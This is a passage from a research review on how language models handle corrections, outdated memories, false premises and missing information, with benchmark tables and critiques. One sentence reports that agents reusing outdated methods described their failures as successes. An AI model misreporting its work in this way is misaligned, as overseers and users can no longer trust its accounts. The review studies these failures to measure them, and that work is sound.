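Xu and colleagues varied the number of turns between a faulty item and its correction. Models without special training failed more often as the delay grew. They also failed the stay test more often as redundant evidence accumulated.

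One possible reason is that the model has to find and replace an item further back in the text. But with a longer delay, the model also writes more lists that leave out the hypothesis it must now restore, and it has more evidence to check again. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Conclusions drawn from an error can cause further mistakes even after the error is corrected. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tests for this with multi-step questions. The agent works out an intermediate answer from the original facts and stores it, then gets the final question only after all the corrections. A later correction leaves more time to build on an error. Fan and colleagues corrected their false reply after a single turn, so the losses in their games may be smaller than they would be with a later correction.

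### A tracking prompt and a reward for overlap

As the simplest remedy they tried, Xu and colleagues prompted the model to keep a set of valid evidence, delete anything the host has replaced, recheck every candidate and let rejected ones return. They also trained the models on one task at a time. The table shows the percentage of cases that Qwen3.5-9B failed.

| Version of the model | Rules, stay | Rules, update | Circuits, stay | Circuits, update |
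|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 60.0 | 43.2 | 62.7 |
| With tracking prompt | 49.0 | 69.0 | 47.4 | 63.5 |
| Trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 12.1 | 15.9 |

The prompt didn't help this model. The small increases in its failure rate could be chance, since each test had only 100 to 200 cases. The prompt did help Qwen2.5-7B, most clearly on circuit stay cases, where the failure rate fell from 99 to 48 per cent. But Qwen2.5-7B still failed at least 80 per cent of the update cases. Describing the procedure is evidently not enough to make either model follow it reliably.

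The training method was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. For each training question, the model wrote eight answers and a program scored each one by how far its list overlapped with the correct list. This score is the Jaccard index. If P is the set of hypotheses the model lists and C is the correct set, then

reward = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

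The numerator is the number of hypotheses in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one. After the correction in the three-rule example, a model that lists only the sum rule scores 1, one that lists all three rules scores 1/3, and one that repeats its old list scores 0.

Partial credit during training reduced failures. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on rules and rewarded only perfect lists, it still failed 22.0 per cent of rule updates and 39.7 per cent of circuit updates. With the overlap reward, it failed 8.0 and 21.4 per cent. When only perfect lists are rewarded, a list with one surplus rule scores the same as a list with nothing right, so the model learns little from near misses.

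The training questions included both redundant evidence and corrections, so the models could not succeed by always keeping their lists the same or always changing them. None of the hidden rules and faults in the test had been answers in training. Training hardly changed scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge. It also made the models less sensitive to delay, especially on the task they had trained on.

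Much of the improvement from training on one task carried over to the other. After training on rules alone, Qwen3.5-9B failed about a third as many circuit updates as before. Training on circuits helped less with rules, and much less for Qwen2.5-7B, which still failed 74 per cent of rule updates.

Park and colleagues found far less transfer from SimplePriority, where a model could succeed just by picking the highest score. BeliefTrack's two tasks both require checking every candidate against the current evidence, and they use the same answer format. The transfer between them is good evidence that the models learned this procedure for more than one kind of material, but weaker evidence that they would revise better in an ordinary conversation, where nobody lists the candidates or marks a statement as a correction.

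### Ranked first but missing from the list

To find out where the errors arise, Xu and colleagues stopped conversations at a scored turn and asked the model to rank all the candidates instead of listing those still possible. They tracked the rank of one correct hypothesis. After a correction, a hypothesis that should have become possible again often stayed low in the ranking, so the model had not accounted for what the correction implied. In other cases, the model ranked a correct hypothesis first but still left it off its list. Training made both problems less common.

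The second result suggests that a model can hold information that it doesn't use in its answer, but there are simpler explanations. Every ranking has to put some hypothesis first, so the model that wrongly crossed off its last surviving rule could still have ranked that rule first, as the least bad of ten rejected candidates. Chance may also contribute, because Qwen3.5-9B produced its rankings with no randomness and its ordinary answers with a good deal of it.

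They also tried to improve the original model without training it, by changing its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They collected cases that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right. At one layer of the network, just before the answer begins, they averaged the difference between the trained and original activations. This average is a direction, v. During new answers, they added a multiple of it to the original model's activations h:

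h′ = h + αv

In rule discovery, this steering reduced failed stays by 78.6 per cent and failed updates by 92.3 per cent. These figures are too optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the layer and the strength α by trying many combinations on the same cases they used for scoring. Circuit diagnosis is the fairer test, because they kept the settings from rule discovery. Failed stays fell by 20.7 per cent in that task and failed updates by 23.5 per cent. So part of what training changes seems to be common to both tasks, though a single direction reproduces only a modest share of the benefit.

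### Changes nobody announces

BeliefTrack's host announces every correction, which people often fail to do. Someone who told an assistant that they cycle to work may mention months later that they have broken a leg, without adding that they can no longer cycle. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies, without stating it, that a stored fact about a user is obsolete. The old fact was true when the user stated it, so the model has to recognise that the world has changed rather than correct a false report.

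In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as with the broken leg and the cycling. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues then placed the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

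For each scenario, the model answers three questions separately. A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds. A false-premise request assumes that it does, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan because the user cycles every day. An open request, such as one for a commuting plan for the week, mentions neither the old fact nor the new one. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8 per cent of the time.

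The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems, which store facts from conversations and supply them to a model later. Both used GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7 per cent overall on its own.

| System | Direct: same fact | Direct: knock-on | False premise: same fact | False premise: knock-on | Open: same fact | Open: knock-on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
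| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Chao and colleagues conclude that recognising an outdated memory does not ensure that a model acts on the new one. When both remarks concerned the same fact, Qwen3.5-27B passed 76 per cent of direct questions and 39 per cent of open requests. So in at least 37 per cent of those scenarios, it recognised when asked directly that the old fact had expired, but its answer to the open request did not reflect the change.

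On knock-on changes, GPT-5.4 did the opposite and passed more open requests than direct questions. A direct question names the old fact, which may draw attention to the old conversation. For example, LightMem's search ranked the old remark first for 88.2 per cent of direct questions but 25.5 per cent of open requests.

The very low scores on false premises may exaggerate the problem. The request that says the user cycles every day comes after the remark about the leg, which could have healed by then. Some of the knock-on changes are also less certain than the scoring implies. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the benchmark's scoring treats the user as no longer living there. The user could instead be on holiday in Arizona, so the best response might be to ask where they are now.

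On open requests, LightMem's search retrieved the new remark 67.8 per cent of the time, but 78.6 per cent of those answers still failed. The system had rarely determined which fact was current. When a new remark arrived, LightMem found the old one among its closest matches in 60.5 per cent of cases but marked only 3.3 per cent of those old entries for updating.

CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues designed in response, makes this decision when it stores the new remark. It labels old facts as current, outdated, replaced or unresolved, and searches for knock-on effects in related areas of the user's life. This greatly improved answers to direct questions and false premises. But while CUPMem passed 91 per cent of direct questions, it passed only 32 per cent of open requests about the same fact. A correct label in memory was not enough to change the plans that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

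Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, offer a reason. They used a separate model, GPT-5.5, to check draft answers for outdated assumptions. It found 88 per cent of these assumptions in answers to direct questions and all of them in answers to false-premise requests, but only 38 per cent in answers to open requests. For example, a list of weekend activities in Seattle assumes that the user lives there without stating it, so there is no claim to check. Sun and He therefore also had their system list what has changed in the user's life and test whether the draft fits each change. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, this raised the overall pass rate from 39.5 to 73.6 per cent.

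Before these repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 63.5 per cent of open requests about the same fact and 61.5 per cent of direct questions. For knock-on changes, it passed 49.0 per cent of open requests and 29.0 per cent of direct questions. The gap between recognising and acting that Chao and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-27B is therefore not universal, although Sun and He gave Claude selected excerpts instead of whole histories and used a different judge.

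The full system rewrote 80 per cent of answers even when nothing had changed, mostly to add a question asking the user to confirm something. A version that made only repairs rewrote only 3 per cent of these answers and still passed 72.3 per cent of the STALE questions. Asking is a sensible response to doubt, but a system that asks this often when nothing has changed has not learned to recognise when a question is needed.

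*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts STALE's knock-on scenarios into a task in which an agent rejoins a team after an absence. With Gemini-3-flash, the agent did badly both when it restored all its old memories (7.8 per cent) and when it started with an empty memory (8.8 per cent). It scored 88.8 per cent when it checked each memory against what had changed, compared with 70.3 per cent for the same model without the check.

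### Old facts beside new ones

STALE combines the difficulties of finding the remark, drawing the inference and using the result. Smaller experiments isolate some of these. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested the search step using 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53 per cent of test questions. The old and new statements both name the athlete, so they match the question about equally well.

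To remove the search problem, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models just four numbered statements, always including the current fact. They told the models that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower one that conflicts with it. When the other three statements were unrelated, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B each answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the obsolete answer.

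The models had given no earlier answers, so the errors can't be explained by a tendency to repeat them, but they might be explained by what the models learned in training. In one question, the old statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and the newer one names Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that many of their obsolete facts are also true in the real world, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a statement being older from the effect of it being familiar.

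Dates help a model identify the current value only if they are correct. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside the correct value from an authoritative source. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain outdated note. When the researchers made the note look as current as they could, including giving it a later date than the correct value, the model followed it every time. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the plain note 19 per cent of the time and the disguised one 63 per cent. The larger models were easier to mislead because they could read the dates correctly. Trusting the later of two dates is usually sound, so their error was more in trusting a false date than in failing to revise.

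Some changes leave no trace in the conversation. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes agents that reuse a method from earlier tasks after a service has silently changed, for example so that the number 0 stands for a different day of the week. The agents reported their failures as successes, and when the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) traces a similar problem to the design of memory systems, which revise what they have stored only when a new message arrives. If a database changes and no message mentions it, the agent can't discover the change by reasoning better about the stored facts and has to query the database again.

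## Reasoning from premises known to be false

A player who accepts a corrected clue gives up the old version and answers every later question from the new one. A false supposition, by contrast, holds for one argument only. For example, from the premises that all pigs are animals and all animals are birds, it follows that all pigs are birds. A model that handles the supposition properly accepts this inference but still says that pigs are not birds when asked directly, so its belief about pigs, in the behavioural sense, stays the same.

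A model given a false premise can fail by refusing to use it because it is false, or by treating it as true when answering questions about the real world. Experiments with logic problems test almost entirely for the first failure.

A model also can't just add a supposition to the facts it has learned. "Pigs are birds" contradicts "pigs are not birds", and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The model therefore has to set some of those facts aside. This is easier in logic problems, where the instructions limit the model to the stated premises.

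### Familiar tasks under changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 kinds of task, each under its usual rules and under changed ones. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base nine instead of base ten. In base ten, 35 + 46 is 81, but in base nine it is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two units, so we write 2 and carry 1. The procedure is the same except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

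A model that has learned addition as a general procedure should do about equally well in base ten and base nine, while one that relies on patterns common in its training text should do worse in base nine. All four models did consistently worse under changed rules but usually beat chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on methods that work only under the usual conditions. To check that the models understood the new rules, the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows 38 in base nine (40).

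Base nine is unusual but not false, so a drop in accuracy there may reflect lack of practice and doesn't show that a known fact interfered. In another task, which comes closer to testing a false premise, the researchers rewrote the premises of FOLIO logic problems to violate common sense.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested the effect of known facts more directly with a benchmark called CounterLogic. The argument about pigs comes from Kumaraguru (2026), in *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals*, a summary by one of the researchers. If P, A and B are the sets of pigs, animals and birds, the argument is:

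P ⊆ A, A ⊆ B, therefore P ⊆ B

An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. For example, the premises "all pigs are animals" and "all animals are birds" imply that all pigs are birds. The conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be false (here, the second), but the argument is still valid. A model that rejects it because pigs aren't birds has judged whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises.

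CounterLogic contains 1,800 problems, 200 for each of nine logical forms. Joishy and colleagues built them from chains of categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, which yield true sentences ("all cats are felines") and false ones ("some cats are not felines"). Half the arguments are valid, and half agree with what a model knows. One of the nine forms is "if p then q; not q; therefore not p". The researchers compare two arguments of this form:

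- If all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. Some aircraft are not planes. Therefore some cars are not vehicles.
- If all vehicles are cars, then all aircraft are planes. Some aircraft are not planes. Therefore some vehicles are not cars.

Both arguments are valid, but only the second has a true conclusion. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly got the second right and the first wrong.

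The researchers tested 11 models on CounterLogic and five other problem sets. The table shows averages of their published scores on valid problems, as percentages. "Flagging" is their remedy, described below.

| Problem set | True conclusion | False conclusion | Gap in points | Gap after flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Syllogisms | 95.7 | 68.5 | 27 | 11 |
| LogicBench | 81.5 | 63.7 | 18 | 1 |
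| FOLIO | 88.5 | 73.1 | 15 | 15 |
| KNOT, implicit conflicts | 32.3 | 19.1 | 13 | 12 |
| CounterLogic | 75.6 | 71.3 | 4 | 3 |
| KNOT, explicit conflicts | 58.9 | 54.7 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 72.1 | 58.4 | 14 | 8 |

The average loss is 14 points. The first version of *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2025) gave it as 27, a fall from 96 to 69 per cent, but those figures match the results for syllogisms alone. On CounterLogic, the benchmark designed to isolate the effect, the gap is only about 4 points.

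The gap on CounterLogic also depends heavily on the logical form. Joishy and colleagues report a gap of more than 30 points for two forms that involve negation, including "p or q; not p; therefore q", but a very small one for simple chains of "if" statements. If these figures cover the same problems as the table, the models must have done slightly better with false conclusions on the other seven forms taken together. Lengthening the chain of reasoning did not widen the gap.

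Outside CounterLogic and the syllogisms, the researchers had no labels showing which conclusions were true, so they used the models' own judgements. Problems with conclusions judged true may therefore differ from those with conclusions judged false in difficulty as well as in truth, which makes the gaps on FOLIO and LogicBench hard to interpret.

### Flagging the conflict first

The remedy, called Flag & Reason, takes two turns. The first prompt shows the model only the conclusion and asks, "Is the following statement factually correct?" After the model answers yes or no, the second gives the whole argument and asks whether the conclusion follows. (The first version of the paper called a similar method Self-Segregate.) Joishy and colleagues report that Flag & Reason narrowed the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points, but the scores in their tables average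 to a gap of nearly 8 points and a gain of about 3.

Almost all the narrowing comes from the syllogisms and LogicBench. On CounterLogic, flagging raised accuracy by about 5 points when the conclusion was true and 6 when it was false, so it helped nearly as much when there was no conflict to flag.

Some of the benefit may come from models answering "yes" more often. The gap covers only valid arguments, where the conclusion follows and "yes" is the right answer. On CounterLogic, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points on valid arguments but by only 1 point on all arguments. Since half the arguments are invalid, accuracy on those must have fallen from about 92 to 88 per cent. The syllogism scores seem to include no invalid arguments, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100.

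The gap also leaves out the opposite error, in which a model accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion is true. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this error often persists when models reason step by step, even if they are told to ignore plausibility. In one example, the premises were that all cows are mammals and that some mammals aren't birds. The model drew a conclusion separating birds from cows, which is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

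Joishy and colleagues call flagging a metacognitive intervention. They argue that the model must acknowledge the boundary between what it knows and what the task requires before it can suppress that knowledge. Their best evidence is that the benefit disappeared when they put both questions in a single prompt. Kumaraguru writes that asking them separately is what produces the benefit. Flagging also changed which sentences in the models' written reasoning were most influential. Many of these had recalled facts or expressed uncertainty, but planning and deduction had more influence with flagging.

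But the researchers do the monitoring here. They decide that a conflict might matter, which sentence to check and when to ask about it. The model only answers a factual question, and nobody asks it whether the answer conflicts with the premises. In Nelson and Narens's terms, metacognition would require the model to notice the conflict itself and change its approach in response.

The first question may simply make the second one clearer. Joishy and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each CounterLogic argument as a short passage and an ordinary question, without phrases such as "in this context". A question like "Are there any cars that aren't considered vehicles?" can sound like a question about real cars, even though the instructions say to consider only logical validity. After answering the factual question, the model may be more likely to treat the next one as a question about the argument.

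Asking an irrelevant question first would show whether an extra turn alone helps. The researchers could also tell the model that the conclusion is false instead of asking. If that worked equally well, the model would not need to recognise the conflict itself. Asking the factual question again after the argument would test for the other failure, in which the model comes to believe the premise.

### Stronger reasoning models

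Two of the 11 models were trained to reason at length before answering, and they scored almost equally well on syllogisms with true and false conclusions. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7 per cent on both, and a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.6 and 97.6 per cent. Flagging had little effect on their average scores over the six problem sets, with o3-mini gaining 1 point and the DeepSeek model losing a fraction of a point.

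Newer models do even better on syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Accuracy differed by an average of 10.8 points between syllogisms where logic and plausibility agreed and those where they conflicted. The difference was below 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, which were all at least 99 per cent accurate. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 made one mistake on 256 syllogisms with ordinary words and none when long random symbols replaced the words.

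The large differences that Poddar and colleagues found in weaker models are less informative, because they counted conclusions made of nonsense words as implausible, which left many more implausible conclusions than plausible ones. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore show a difference of 52 points even if plausibility had no influence on it. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking showed a difference of 28 points, but it also rejected more than half of all valid arguments.

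Strict logic can be a poor guide to reasoning from false suppositions. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested 200 inferences, some of which are valid in formal logic but seem strange to most people. One example starts from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. This is valid because classical logic treats an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. The four reasoning models accepted nearly all inferences of this kind.

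This is the right answer to a question about formal validity, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know what would happen if a false statement were true. Telling the models to judge by common sense and relevance changed their answers only partly. Another prompt told them to decide first whether an inference was formally valid and then whether it was acceptable. As with flagging, putting two steps in one prompt wasn't enough, and the models still tended to fall back on their usual way of reasoning.

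### The stored fact and the contrary claim

When a prompt contradicts a fact a model knows, the model's answer doesn't show whether that fact still played a part in its reasoning. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of both the fact and the contrary claim inside Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B. In one example, the prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer.

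For each position and layer in this reasoning, the researchers copied the network's activations into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the text it produced mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that position and layer. The "dominance" of an answer b is the share of the positions and layers examined at which it is present:

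BD(b) = places where b is present / places examined

The score is the dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the true answer dominates. The table shows the median score for 300 factual questions under each condition.

| Text before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
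| False claim with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False claim from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The false claim had a much larger effect than a neutral mention of the same city, so repetition of the name can't explain the result. The source mattered too, though less than the claim itself.

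Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these internal representations beliefs without meaning that the model holds them to be true. A representation of New York counts as a belief even if the model is rejecting New York. In the behavioural sense, the model's belief is its final answer, and dominance measures how prominent each candidate was while the model was reaching that answer.

Dominance predicted the final answer 90 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a count of how often each candidate answer appeared in the written reasoning. When models resisted the false claim, the false answer was still strongly present in 64 per cent of cases, so a model can process a claim extensively without adopting it. When models adopted the claim, the true answer had usually almost vanished from their reasoning, though they could still answer correctly when nobody made the claim.

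To test whether these representations affect the answer, the researchers added the representation of the rejected candidate during the reasoning. This shifted the final decision towards that candidate in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A somewhat stronger addition changed the answer itself in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent for an unrelated representation.

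The evidence for metacognition is weaker. The models saw 30 questions labelled with low, medium or high dominance, with no explanation of the labels, and then labelled new ones. Llama and Gemma labelled 42 to 54 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Each model also predicted its own labels better than the other's. When the researchers injected the false answer's representation into Gemma, the share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17 to 47 per cent. But they had chosen the injected representation using the same measure that defined the labels. They acknowledge that ordinary processing of the added content could produce the new label without a separate process that monitors the model's state.

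They also examined cases in which both answers were prominent at once, which they treat as internal conflict. When instructed to trust the user, Llama adopted the false claim in 39 per cent of low-conflict cases and 53 per cent of high-conflict ones. When instructed to trust its own knowledge, it did so in 11 per cent of low-conflict cases and 7 per cent of high-conflict ones. Llama therefore followed both instructions more closely when conflict was high, as we would expect if it detected the conflict and used the instruction to resolve it.

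They also strengthened both representations in cases where Llama had given the true answer. The answer changed in 10.3 per cent of cases when Llama had been told to trust the user and in 1.4 per cent when it had been told to trust its own knowledge. This fits the same explanation, but in the first group Llama had answered against its instruction. Such answers may be less stable to begin with, in which case any push in the instructed direction would change more of them.

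## Finding out which question is missing

In the experiments on false premises, the prompt contained everything the model needed to reach the right answer, but users often leave something out. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives a simple example in which Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many she has now. Reasoning alone can't produce the number, so the useful response is to ask how many eggs she had at first.

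### What makes a problem underspecified

Li, Kim and Wang describe such problems as constraint satisfaction problems, which have five parts:

⟨X, D, C, A, y⟩

X is a set of variables, D lists the values each variable can take, C is a set of constraints on the variables, A contains the known values, and y is the target. For Janet, x₀ is the number of eggs she had and x₁ is the number she ate. The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, and the only known value is x₁ = 1. The problem is underspecified because more than one value of y fits the constraint and the known value.

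Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extend this account to problems that lack several facts. Let Ω be the set of all complete assignments of values that fit C and A. A set S of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would always settle the target:

for all ω and ω′ in Ω, if ω and ω′ agree on S, then y(ω) = y(ω′)

The degree of underspecification, k, is the size of the smallest sufficient set. For Janet's eggs, k is 1. Suppose two switches control a lamp, which is lit when exactly one of them is up. If we know neither position, k is 2, and learning only one leaves us as unsure about the lamp as before.

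A minimal sufficient set of unknown facts must determine the answer whatever their values turn out to be, whereas a minimal set of given clues only has to do so for the values stated.

Some hidden answers therefore take fewer than k questions to find. Suppose an animal that can swim is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and a player may ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. Telling all four apart takes all three questions, so k is 3. But a yes about gills identifies the shark immediately. The turtle needs all three questions. Huang and colleagues say that the penguin does, but a yes about feathers is enough to identify it.

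An underspecified problem lacks a fact needed to solve it, while an ambiguous request has several possible meanings. "What was the operating loss carryforward?" is ambiguous if a table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model only needs to know which year the user means. In the problem about Janet's eggs, the meaning is clear but a number is missing. Huang and colleagues argue that missing facts are harder to notice, because the competing readings of an ambiguous request are in the text, whereas a model can silently assume a value for a missing fact and answer confidently.

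### One missing fact

QuestBench contains only problems with k of at most 1. The model sees a list of questions and has to choose one that would settle the target. The school mathematics problems come both in words and as equations. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person, Alice, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and ask whether she has some other property. In the planning problems, the model knows only part of how some blocks are stacked and needs the shortest way to rearrange them.

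The best models of 2024 and early 2025 scored above 80 per cent on school mathematics but only 40 to 50 per cent on logic and planning. OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct question for 98.0 per cent of the equations, 91.3 per cent of the word problems, 49.9 per cent of the logic problems and 42.3 per cent of the planning problems. A simple conventional program that searched through the rules to a depth of five steps solved 80.6 per cent of the logic problems.

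Li, Kim and Wang then kept only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's planning score from 47.3 to 53.8 per cent and left its logic score at 37.4. They conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to find the right question.

The planning result supports this conclusion better than the logic result. The answer to a logic problem is true or false, and a model passed the filter if it answered at least one completed version correctly, so guessing was often enough. The filter removed none of Gemini's 1,150 logic problems. Even Gemma 2 2B, a small model that almost never chose a right question, passed the filter on 1,101 of them.

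Another test mixed complete problems with incomplete ones and allowed "not sure" as an answer. In planning, 41.8 per cent of the problems were incomplete, but three leading models gave that answer only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the time. The ability to detect that a fact was missing was also only weakly related to the ability to identify which one. The rank correlation between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was about 0.1 in logic and planning and below 0.3 in mathematics.

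### Several missing facts

MT-InfoSeek, a benchmark Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, lets the model ask questions over several turns. It has 5,251 problems, in which up to four facts are jointly missing. They cover school arithmetic, the rules about Alice, networks of genes that switch one another on and off, medical decisions and the game Twenty Questions. Each problem yields one or more tasks, for a total of 9,006. In the logic problems, for example, the same opening facts appear once with a true target and once with a false one, so a model can't do well by always guessing the more likely answer.

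The benchmark separately scores final sufficiency, which is whether the facts a model has gathered settle the target, and final accuracy, which is whether its answer is right. This matters because a model can answer correctly without asking any questions. In MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters chose the right option in 58 to 69 per cent of cases from the incomplete opening description alone.

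The table shows results for the logic problems, in per cent except for the last column. The program answered truthfully but chose replies that left the target undetermined for as long as possible.

| Model | Enough facts, 1 missing | Enough facts, 2 missing | Enough facts, 3 missing | Right answer, 3 missing | Asked more than needed, 3 missing | Questions asked, 3 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
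| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 79.0 | 5.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium effort | 75.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 69.5 | 46.0 | 5.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 94.5 | 60.3 | 40.5 | 67.5 | 27.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71.0 | 49.0 | 27.5 | 61.8 | 23.3 | 3.7 |

With three facts missing, Gemini-3.1-Pro gathered enough information in 38.0 per cent of tasks but answered 69.8 per cent correctly. Guessing accounts for the difference. If a model is always right when it has enough facts and tosses a coin otherwise, and s is its sufficiency, its accuracy should be

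s + (1 − s) / 2

For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the formula gives 69.0 per cent, almost exactly the model's real score. It is also within about 3 points of the real score for every other model in the table except gpt-oss-20B, which did somewhat worse than predicted.

GPT-5 gathered enough facts in almost every task, but in about four out of five tasks it kept asking questions after it had them. This is a fault because its prompt told it to use as few questions as possible, though it is much less harmful than guessing. GPT-5's willingness to keep asking doesn't fully explain its success, since the small model gpt-oss-20B asked more questions and had enough facts only half the time.

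The ranking changes completely in the gene networks. In these tasks, a model learns the rules by which genes switch one another on and off, asks about the genes' starting states and predicts the final state of one gene. With four facts missing, Gemini-3.1-Pro gathered enough information in 90.5 per cent of tasks and GPT-5 in 51.5 per cent. Models had ten turns, and most tasks had no more than ten genes to ask about, so asking about every gene would usually have been enough. GPT-5 stopped after 2.9 questions on average, which shows that a model that asks too much in one kind of problem can ask too little in another.

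### How many facts, and which ones

Before the question-and-answer test, Huang and colleagues gave models the logic problems and asked how many facts were missing. The models called only 0.6 per cent of the problems complete, but they were much worse at counting the missing facts. When two facts were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as they were too high. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5 per cent of problems with one missing fact, 50.0 per cent with two and 25.5 per cent with three.

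The 0.6 per cent is weaker evidence of good monitoring than it seems, because every logic problem in the benchmark was incomplete. A model that always reported a gap would have scored perfectly. QuestBench's mixture of complete and incomplete problems is a better test, and models did badly on its planning problems.

Harder arithmetic problems give another reason for doubt. The prompt told the models to decide whether they had enough information. With one fact missing, Qwen3-30B-A3B asked 0.46 questions per problem on average, so it must have answered more than half of them without asking anything. GPT-5-mini gathered enough facts in all of these problems, and with up to four facts missing it asked almost exactly as many questions as it needed.

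Next, the models had to name the missing facts in advance. No model chose the exact minimal set in more than 40 per cent of logic problems with two facts missing, or in more than 20 per cent with three. Most of these problems have several minimal sets, but the researchers picked one for each problem. They forbade questions that would have allowed the others, so that models didn't lose points for an equally good choice.

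But the wording of the prompt probably lowered the scores. It let a model choose up to four facts and asked for the most informative combination, without asking for the smallest. A model might therefore add a fact it didn't need, and its answer would count as wrong. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 that exactly one fact was missing, its score rose from 31.0 to 58.5 per cent. When three facts were missing, giving the number didn't help. GPT-5 scored 17.5 per cent without it and 16.5 per cent with it.

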